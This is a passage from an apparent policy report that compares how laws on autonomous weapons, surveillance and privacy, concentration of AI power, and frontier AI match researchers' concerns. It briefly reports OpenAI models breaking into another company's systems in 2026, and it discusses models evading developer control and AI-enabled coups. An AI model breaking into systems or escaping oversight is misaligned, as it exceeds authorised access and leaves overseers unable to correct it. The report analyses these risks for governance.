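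Russia is partly right that existing law is enough, because an indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But that law does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon, which is what governments disagree about. Most governments at the review conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

These objections are strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons and weakest against a ban on those designed to attack people. The narrower ban would still allow missile defences and would address much of what researchers object to. Its supporters could negotiate it outside the CCW so that no single state could veto it, as governments did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armies have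 so far used drones that strike independently only in select instances, so states would give up less under a ban agreed soon than under a later one. The ban would not bind Russia or the United States unless they chose to join.

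## Do the rules on surveillance and privacy match researchers' concern?

Europe, China and about twenty American states have binding laws on how companies use personal data, but regulators have rarely penalised AI developers over the data in their models. Governments face weaker limits on how they watch people. The EU's ban on live face recognition has exceptions for police and doesn't cover national security. American agencies can buy records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and China's rules place few limits on police cameras.

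### How AI changes data use and surveillance

Surveys often combine worries about companies misusing personal data with worries about states watching their populations. Privacy ranked only joint ninth in the open answers that O’Donovan and colleagues collected. Control by authoritarian rulers ranked third among the eleven scenarios that Grace and colleagues listed.

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a string of numbers and compares it with strings made from other pictures. Police once needed officers to watch footage, but they can now search thousands of cameras for one person in minutes. At that scale, even a small error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose cameras scan 200,000 passers-by in a day, ten of whom are wanted. If the software catches all ten but also flags one in every thousand innocent people, about 200 of its roughly 210 alerts will be mistakes.

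AI also makes it easier to link records that reveal little on their own. A file of phone locations may contain no names, but if a phone is at one address every night and at one office every weekday, its owner can probably be identified from a property register and a staff page. If the same phone is at a cancer clinic each month, software can infer an illness that the owner never disclosed.

Language models remove a different limit, the time it takes to read. At ten seconds a message, an analyst would need about 2,800 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to read a million private messages. A language model could sort them by political opinion far faster. If each message were 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments companies charge by), this would cost about $100 at a price of $1 per million tokens.

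A retailer and a secret police force can use the same surveillance tools, but a retailer may raise someone's prices or refuse them credit, while the police can arrest them.

### What researchers think about training data

Only about a quarter of respondents to UCL's survey would let companies train AI on anything public. The strictest option was to require explicit permission from the original creator, and 47% of academics chose it. Researchers in industry, whose employers might benefit from free data, chose it nearly as often, at 43%.

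In a 2023 poll, 37% of the British public said companies should get explicit permission, a smaller share than among the researchers. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers, about half of each group wanted companies to get explicit permission.

The answers to this question are weaker evidence about privacy than they might seem, because the UCL team included it in response to disputes over copyright, and "original creator" describes a novelist better than a patient whose illness a relative mentions online. A researcher could want novelists to be paid but not worry about personal data.

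### European data protection law and AI companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, even data that anyone can find online, so it covers training AI on personal data. One ground is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its interest. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but enforcement against AI developers has been patchy.

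Italy went furthest when its regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

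Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one EU country answers primarily to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, but it opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the ruling exposed a structural weakness, in that a company could launch a product, then open an office elsewhere in the EU and escape the regulator already investigating it.

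Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023. By March 2026 none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The paper suggests that some of these cases may have been absorbed or frozen because OpenAI moved to Ireland.

Fines alone understate what regulators have achieved, however. The same article gives several examples:

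- After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI took only weeks to add a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training.
- Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year after pressure from the Irish regulator. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and some removal of identifying details.
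- The Irish regulator went to court in August 2024 to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently.
- Italy has kept the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek out of its market.

These changes affect products that hundreds of millions of people use. But competitors can't tell from one company's agreement what the law requires of them, and a company may agree to less than a court would have ordered. Italy fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, so the failure of the OpenAI case hasn't ended penalties altogether.

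Slow enforcement of privacy rules is a bigger problem for AI than for an ordinary database. A developer can't easily remove one person's data from a trained model the way a bank can delete a customer's row from a table, because training spreads the data's influence across billions of numbers. If a regulator takes two years to reach a decision, it may be too late to do much more than impose a fine.

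### Proposals to loosen the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that delays some of the AI Act's duties took effect in July 2026. The part on data is not yet law, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as simplification. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

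The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that some pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, would fall outside the GDPR. AI makes such records easier to link back to people, so the change could have removed legal protection just as that protection became more useful. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The member states kept the existing definition.

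They did accept a new article that would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. People would keep a right to object. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb's *AI* (2026) says that Germany supported it.

noyb, an Austrian campaign group, reads the article as a presumption that an AI company's interest outweighs everyone else's. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". The group points out that the rule would cover people who have never used an AI product, as well as posts they wrote decades ago.

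KIberblick notes that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, though lawyers dispute whether the law allows this. The new article would therefore change companies' behaviour less than noyb's language suggests. It would affect regulators more, since they secured concessions from Meta and others partly because the law was uncertain. If the article settles the question in companies' favour, regulators will have less bargaining power.

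The proposal also matches researchers' views poorly. Most of the UCL respondents who wanted limits on training chose explicit permission. Only about a fifth of all respondents chose an opt-out, the option closest to the right to object. The outcome is still open, since the groups in Parliament were far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

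### American privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate statutes protect health records, children's data and credit reports. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used that power on AI. In 2021 it made a photo app delete face recognition models trained on users' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after the company's system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

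About twenty states have general privacy laws, which typically let residents see and delete their data and refuse its sale. Unlike the GDPR, most of these laws exempt information that people have made public, so they cover little of the training data that UCL asked about.

A few states give stronger protection to biometric data, which are measurements of faces, fingerprints and other bodily features. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting such data, and it lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case there over its photo-tagging software, and in 2024 the company, now called Meta, paid Texas $1.4 billion under a similar law. Both sums are far larger than the fine OpenAI avoided in Italy.

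An Illinois case shows how differently the law can treat companies and police. Clearview AI built a search engine for faces from billions of pictures taken from the internet. To settle the case in 2022, it agreed to stop selling access to most private companies nationwide, but police outside Illinois could remain customers.

### The EU's bans and their exceptions

The AI Act bans several kinds of biometric surveillance. Nobody may build a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. Nor may anyone use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes.

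According to Security Boulevard's *Article 5 and the EU AI Act's Absolute Red Lines* (2026), police who rely on an exception must first assess the effect on people's rights, get approval from a judge or an independent authority, and register the system. In an emergency, they can start before completing every step. These conditions would probably stop police from routinely scanning every crowd, as long as whoever approves each use is willing to refuse.

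There are three larger gaps. The Act exempts national security, so intelligence services may do things that police may not. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban also covers only the use of live systems, so European companies can still make them and sell them abroad. Police may also still search recorded footage. The Act treats a search after a short delay as live, but if cameras film a march on Saturday and police identify the marchers on Tuesday, the ban doesn't apply.

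Retrospective searches will come under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which in many cases require outside approval. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it easier to ban Pride marches, set fines of up to €500 for taking part in a banned assembly, and let the authorities use face recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes for which the AI Act allows live identification. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the law's legality would depend on whether police used live or retrospective software.

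The Budapest march went ahead in June 2025 despite the ban. That September, before a march in Pécs, three rights groups urged the Commission to open proceedings against Hungary. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) sets out their argument that the law allows live identification and directly breaches the Act. People deciding whether to march can't know if police will run the search during the march or later, so the threat of being identified may keep them at home either way.

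### Enforcement of the bans so far

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 governments were still choosing the enforcement authorities, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Denmark had still not named a national supervisor when the enforcement rules took effect, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Authorities do not appear to have announced any penalty under the bans by early December.

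Four months is too short to call the bans a failure, and a private individual could have challenged an illegal use in court before August. But for a year and a half, no authority was responsible for checking whether police complied.

Most governments told the Commission they saw no need to change the list of bans. They gave much of this advice in May and June 2025, after Hungary had passed its law. The bans were only a few months old, and many governments said they had too little experience to judge, so their advice is weak evidence that the list is complete.

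According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026), EU legislators have since added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. They quickly extended the list to cover a harm that mostly comes from companies and private users, but the exceptions for police and national security remain.

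### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty requires its parties to make sure AI used by public bodies respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess risks, protect privacy and give people a way to complain. Each party can either apply the treaty's principles directly to companies or take other measures towards the same aims.

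This treaty is unusual because it puts the state's own use of AI first. But parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international human rights law. The treaty has no court. Instead, a conference of the parties reviews how governments carry it out. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and a year after it opened for signature, it did not have enough ratifications.

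In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights applied an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, to face recognition. It found that Russia had violated a man's rights to privacy and free expression by using the technology to find and arrest him after a peaceful one-man protest in the Moscow metro. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then and could ignore the judgment. Still, the case shows that European human rights law covers such surveillance even where no AI law does, at least for governments that obey the court.

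### What American agencies may buy and scan

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Many phone apps sell similar information to data brokers, and federal agencies have bought it from the brokers without a warrant. The agencies argue that the ruling covers demands for data, not purchases on an open market.

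That argument was easier to accept when agencies could analyse little of what they bought. With AI, they can combine location histories, browsing records and public posts into a profile of almost anyone, and profiling each additional person costs almost nothing. This kind of analysis was also why Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limit on mass surveillance of Americans.

In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required government agencies to get a court order before buying people's personal data from brokers, but the Senate did not pass it. US intelligence agencies adopted their own policy for sensitive commercial data that year, but they can rewrite it themselves. In 2025, Montana became the first state to stop its own police from buying such data without a court order.

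Federal rules on face recognition are similarly thin. A White House memorandum of April 2025 tells agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, including many uses of biometric identification, but it allows waivers and doesn't cover national security systems. Immigration agents have used a phone app since 2025 to identify people they stop in the street. Some states and cities go further. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019. After Detroit police jailed an innocent man, the city agreed in 2024 that officers would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

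### China's rules on face recognition

China has some of the world's most detailed rules on face recognition. Under rules in force since June 2025, an organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need to use it, and usually the person's separate consent. It may not make face scans the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, or put face recognition cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. Anyone who stores face data on 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities.

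Chinese regulators do enforce privacy law against companies. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion, partly for excessively collecting 107 million items of passengers' face data.

The state has much more freedom. Organisations may install cameras in public places where public security requires it, and China's privacy law lets state bodies process personal data without consent to carry out their legal duties. Police can also choose not to notify people if doing so would interfere with police work. Since the police help define what public security requires, the rules do little to prevent the political surveillance that worried AI Impacts' respondents. The rules may even help the state learn which companies hold large collections of faces.

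### Are companies better governed than states?

The table applies the four tests to the main rules on each side.

| Rule | What does it cover? | Does it bind? | Is it in force? | Has an authority enforced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies' use of personal data, including for AI training | Yes | Since 2018 | Yes, but with few final penalties on AI developers |
| US state privacy laws | Companies' data in about twenty states, mostly excluding public posts | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with the largest sums for biometric data |
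| EU AI Act's ban on live identification | Police in public places, with exceptions; not national security | Yes | Since February 2025 | No known penalty |
| Council of Europe convention | Mainly public bodies; national security is optional | Once ratified | After five ratifications | No court of its own |
| US limits on buying data | Some agencies and one state's police | Partly | Yes | Little public evidence |
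| China's face recognition rules | Companies and other organisations; police largely exempt | Yes | Since June 2025 | Under wider privacy law, against companies |

Privacy from companies is among the better governed of researchers' concerns. Several of the world's largest economies have binding rules on it, and regulators have used many of these rules to win money or changes to products. It is also one of the most mentioned risks in US federal AI documents. Governance is weakest on training on public data, which is what UCL specifically asked about, and the EU may soon weaken it further.

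State surveillance is less well governed, but it isn't the least governed risk. European police are subject to a binding ban and a human rights court, while no treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. The mismatch between rules and concern is much greater for intelligence agencies and authoritarian governments, which can do the most damage and face the fewest limits. Governments have a reason to regulate companies more strictly than themselves, since limiting state surveillance means giving up some of their own power.

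The two kinds of rule also depend on each other. An American agency can buy location histories only because companies were free to collect and sell them, and Clearview could offer police a face search engine only because it had copied people's photos without asking. Stricter limits on companies would leave states with less data to buy or seize, while a looser GDPR could make surveillance easier even if the law on police stayed the same.

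## Is anything being done about the concentration of power?

Competition authorities in Europe and the United States have begun to act on the market power of large AI companies. On 8 December 2026 the EU extended its strictest rules for digital platforms to the two biggest cloud providers. Governments are also building public computing facilities, which may make researchers less dependent on industry. Far fewer rules address the use of AI by a government or small group to take or keep political power, although most respondents to AI Impacts' survey were seriously concerned about authoritarian control.

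### Three kinds of concentrated power

In surveys, "concentration of power" refers to at least three risks. A few companies could dominate the market for AI and shut out rivals. A few companies could steer research by deciding which problems get money and computing power. Or a government or small group could use AI to control a population and stay in charge. These can occur separately. For example, a dozen competing companies could all sell surveillance tools to the same dictator.

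| Survey | What the question or category covered | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, open answers | Control of AI by a few dominant actors | Mainly the market |
| UCL, agreement question | Whether industry has too big a role in setting research priorities | Research |
| European policy Delphi | Power of AI companies | The market |
| AI Impacts | Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | Political |
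| LEAP | How many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040 | Political |
| Bao | AI giving some people too much power | Any |
| Delphi study of 272 experts | Power and resources held by "certain entities or groups", and unequal benefits | Any, plus inequality |

The last definition is the broadest. Saeri and colleagues report a consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to this risk, but some panellists could have been worried about coups and others about wages.

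### What researchers think of industry's influence

Most of the researchers who answered the UCL survey thought industry had too much say over research priorities, and most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open source" undefined, so some respondents may have pictured a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, while others may have pictured one whose code and training data are public as well.

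University researchers made up most of the sample, and they have a stake in both answers. Companies have hired away many of their colleagues, and free models would help them do research they couldn't otherwise afford. But few named these problems as their main worry. Only 0.9% of open answers concerned the norms and direction of AI research, and 0.6% concerned its cost.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream": they were more willing to consult people about how to use AI than about what to develop. Researchers who want industry to have less control may therefore want scientists rather than voters to have more.

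### The European policy Delphi

European policy specialists worried more about corporate power than the UCL respondents did. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round Delphi study from April to June 2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part, mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks and other non-profits. Unlike most Delphi studies, it aimed more to map disagreements and policy options than to reach a consensus.

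The 22 first-round participants could each choose up to three main risks to democratic societies. Twelve chose the power of AI companies, ten chose disinformation, and five chose privacy and surveillance. Participants also ranked seven emerging issues. AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, came first with an average rank of 3.4, followed by the power of a few major companies with 3.5 and the need for global governance with 3.6. The order of these three means little because the averages are so close and there were so few participants.

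In the second round, nineteen participants rated seven policies the EU could adopt to address concentration in the AI industry, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Policy | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Build public AI infrastructure, such as shared computing power | 4.42 |
| Enforce competition rules more strictly | 4.32 |
| Support start-ups and smaller companies | 3.95 |
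| Increase joint EU funding | 3.68 |
| Invest in key industries such as semiconductors | 3.58 |
| Invest much more in open-source AI | 3.53 |
| Grow Europe's own large AI companies | 2.79 |

These experts evidently didn't think replacing big American companies with European ones would solve the problem. One pointed out that a European company would face the same competitive pressures. Only one participant in this round worked in industry, so the low score may partly reflect who was asked.

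### From computing power to political power

The concentration of power starts with the cost of training AI. If training a leading model takes 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, before the buildings, electricity and staff. Few organisations can pay that, so most AI developers rent computers from a cloud company or accept its investment. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

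A company that trains a model can use it first and keep the best version private. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could acquire abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without democratic checks. If the model also speeds up AI research, the company's lead may grow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further, arguing that AI's compounding advantages "systematically eliminate competition over time". The record so far doesn't support that. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading American models in early 2025 with far fewer resources than its rivals.

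Commercial power can then become political power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws make them richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by shaping regulation or filing enormous numbers of patents. A government that depended on one company's models for its defence would also find that company hard to regulate.

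For now, governments can overpower AI companies, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. But the US government could drop Anthropic easily because OpenAI was ready to replace it. If a single company had dominated the industry, the government would have had much less leverage.

### Strikes, taxes and consent

Ordinary people have power over companies and governments partly because both need their work. Workers can strike, and a state funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence without anyone planning it. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that share would fall, strikes would lose their effect, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits.

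Some writers compare this future with oil states, which earn much of their revenue without their citizens' labour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's version, the "intelligence curse", in which owners of capital create wealth by renting AI workers instead of hiring people. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass a tax on the use of AI models before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

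The comparison is better evidence about political rights than about poverty. *Position* describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong, since both states spend heavily on their citizens, but they give them little say in government. Norway is a counterexample even on rights, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. Pensioners are another problem for the theory. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend a lot on them because they vote. Elections might therefore protect people who have no economic leverage, as long as those in power still have to hold elections.

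Power also depends on soldiers and officials being willing to obey. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. A small group with AI-controlled weapons and AI officials would need far fewer people to obey. This threat is more direct than the gradual loss of bargaining power, but it requires governments to hand over much more of their armed forces to AI than they have so far.

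People might replace some of their lost leverage by withholding information instead of labour. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that the people who supply AI companies with information negotiate together. American competition law could obstruct this, because it protects employees' unions but may treat freelance writers who agree on a price as a cartel.

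### Competition cases on chips, partnerships and AI services

Competition law generally doesn't forbid a company to be large. It forbids abusing a dominant position, and it lets authorities block mergers that would reduce competition. Authorities have used both powers in markets that matter to AI:

- **Chips.** The FTC sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase. News organisations reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia's conduct, but it had brought no case by the end of 2025.
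- **Partnerships.** The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules didn't apply. The FTC's staff report described possible harm to competition without accusing any company of breaking the law.
- **AI services.** After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, an American court ordered it in September 2025 to share some search data with competitors. The court also barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini assistant. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a case over Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp.

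The order against Google is the most important of these for AI, because it stops the company from extending an old monopoly into a new market. Partnerships have been harder to challenge, because an investor can influence a developer through computing power and contracts without gaining the formal control that merger law covers.

### The Digital Markets Act and the cloud

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", meaning platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. These duties apply without authorities first having to prove an abuse, which can take years. A company normally qualifies by meeting size thresholds, including at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that cloud companies had avoided designation because they mostly sell to businesses, which makes individual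 users hard to count.

The Commission can also designate a company after an investigation. It opened inquiries into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in November 2025 and told both companies in June 2026 that they appeared to qualify, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced on 8 December that both services had been designated. They are the first cloud services designated under the law.

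The Commission's decision covers Amazon, which has about 28% of the world cloud market, and Microsoft, which has 21%, but not Google, which has 14%. The Commission found that proprietary technology makes it hard for customers to leave, and that the companies' large investments in AI make leaving even harder. Within six months, Amazon and Microsoft must let customers move data continuously and switch between software offered through their clouds, or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

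These duties could help a hospital move its records and AI tools from Azure to a smaller provider, but they won't make it much cheaper to train a leading model. Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's other articles were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits such services. The DMA's list of services also doesn't include AI models, although a chatbot might count as a search engine or a virtual assistant.

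### Public computers and open models

Public computing was the European experts' favourite remedy, and governments have started to pay for it. The EU is setting up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers for researchers and smaller companies. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Since 2024 the United States has piloted a National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers, data and models. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, in 2025.

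These programmes could greatly help academic research, where a few hundred chips may be enough to test an idea. They are less likely to reduce the largest companies' market power. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, compared with about €20 billion for the planned European fund. Public programmes also buy most of their chips from Nvidia, so they strengthen one dominant company while reducing dependence on others.

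Governments support open models mostly through policy rather than law. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages developers to release them. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Swiss public institutions released their own open model, Apertus, in 2025. A university or small company can work with an open model without the developer's permission, but running a large one still requires expensive computers. Some experts in the European Delphi also noted that investing in open-source AI doesn't necessarily limit market power.

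### Rules against using AI to hold power

The Council of Europe's AI convention contains the closest thing to a rule against AI-assisted takeovers. Its parties must adopt measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. But governments choose the measures, and they can exempt national security activities, where a coup would probably begin.

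The EU's AI Act bans some tools that an authoritarian government might want, such as social scoring, which penalises people for unrelated behaviour. It also treats systems designed to influence voters as high-risk. Neither provision would stop a government from using AI to replace officials who are reluctant to follow its orders.

Elsewhere, the main protections are older and more general: elections, courts, constitutions and soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders. They were designed for governments staffed by people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and preventing any one person from controlling the most powerful systems. Anthropic instructs Claude, in its published principles, not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, but this commitment is voluntary and the company can change it.

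| Measure | Which kind of power does it cover? | Does it bind? | Is it in force? | Has an authority enforced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | The market | Yes | Yes | Yes, including an order covering Google's AI assistant |
| Digital Markets Act | The market | Yes, for gatekeepers | Yes, with cloud duties from June 2027 | Yes, but not yet on cloud services |
| Public computing | Mainly research | No, it is spending | Partly built | Not applicable |
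| Support for open models | The market and research | Mostly not | Partly | Not applicable |
| Council of Europe convention | Political | Once ratified, with a national security exception | After five ratifications | No court of its own |

### When safety rules favour large companies

Measures against dangerous AI can concentrate power further. If a licence required $20 million of safety testing, it would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.2% of its revenue, and a company with $50 million in revenue 40%. Keeping a model's weights secret protects them from thieves and terrorists, but it also lets a few executives decide what everyone else may do with the model.

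The case for restricting the release of model weights is that a release is irreversible. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, one malicious user among millions might be enough to start a pandemic, however responsible the rest were. More competition could also worsen the race between developers, which the Delphi panel of 272 experts rated about as severe as the concentration of power.

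The case for openness is that secrecy shuts out the people most likely to notice abuse. Outside researchers can't test a model without access to it, and a company or government with sole access to a powerful system could use it against rivals and critics. Dangerous knowledge may spread through theft or imitation even if models are kept secret, while political power is hard to take back from someone who can use AI to defend it.

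*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide release is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on who can challenge decisions. The argument for restriction is much stronger for a model that could help make biological weapons than for an ordinary one, so a rule based on tested capabilities would not restrict most open models. Exempting small developers of less capable models would also reduce the cost problem.

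Some safety rules could limit the concentration of power. If companies had to disclose their most capable internal models, outsiders would know which of them holds a dangerous advantage. But a rule that let one official decide which models to approve would give the government power over every developer, including those whose models the government's critics use. Courts or an independent regulator would need to be able to overrule that official.

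## What do laws on the most capable AI systems do about dangerous capabilities and loss of control?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. These laws cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but the state laws mostly require developers to write and publish documents and file reports. None of the four laws clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone that its models had broken into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. The US has no comparable federal law, but in June the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours.

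### Duties in Europe and three American states

All four laws single out the largest developers by revenue, by the computing power used to train a model, or by both. Computing power is measured here in training operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Dates and deadlines | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models, normally those above 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents | In force since August 2025; incident reports "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
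| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force from 1 January 2027; 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
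| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Civil penalties |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first American state to require audits of such companies.

As written, the EU's rules go furthest, because they require developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while others must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026.

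SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the company. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. An analysis by the California Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for any of this. But it is illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework or to make a false or misleading statement about following it. Developers also can't punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

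### The dangers the laws name

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. The incident has to involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
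- evading the control of its developer or user

The EU's code of practice lists almost the same dangers and adds large-scale harmful manipulation of people. California's threshold is far lower than the Delphi panel's threshold for a catastrophe, but it covers only harm from a "single incident", not harm that accumulates. A million separate frauds costing $2,000 each would not count, even though they would total $2 billion.

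The cyberattack clause also leaves out attacks that people direct. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malware but chooses each target itself, the model hasn't acted without oversight, so the attack falls under ordinary criminal law. American law already forbids breaking into computers, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop biological weapons, with or without AI.

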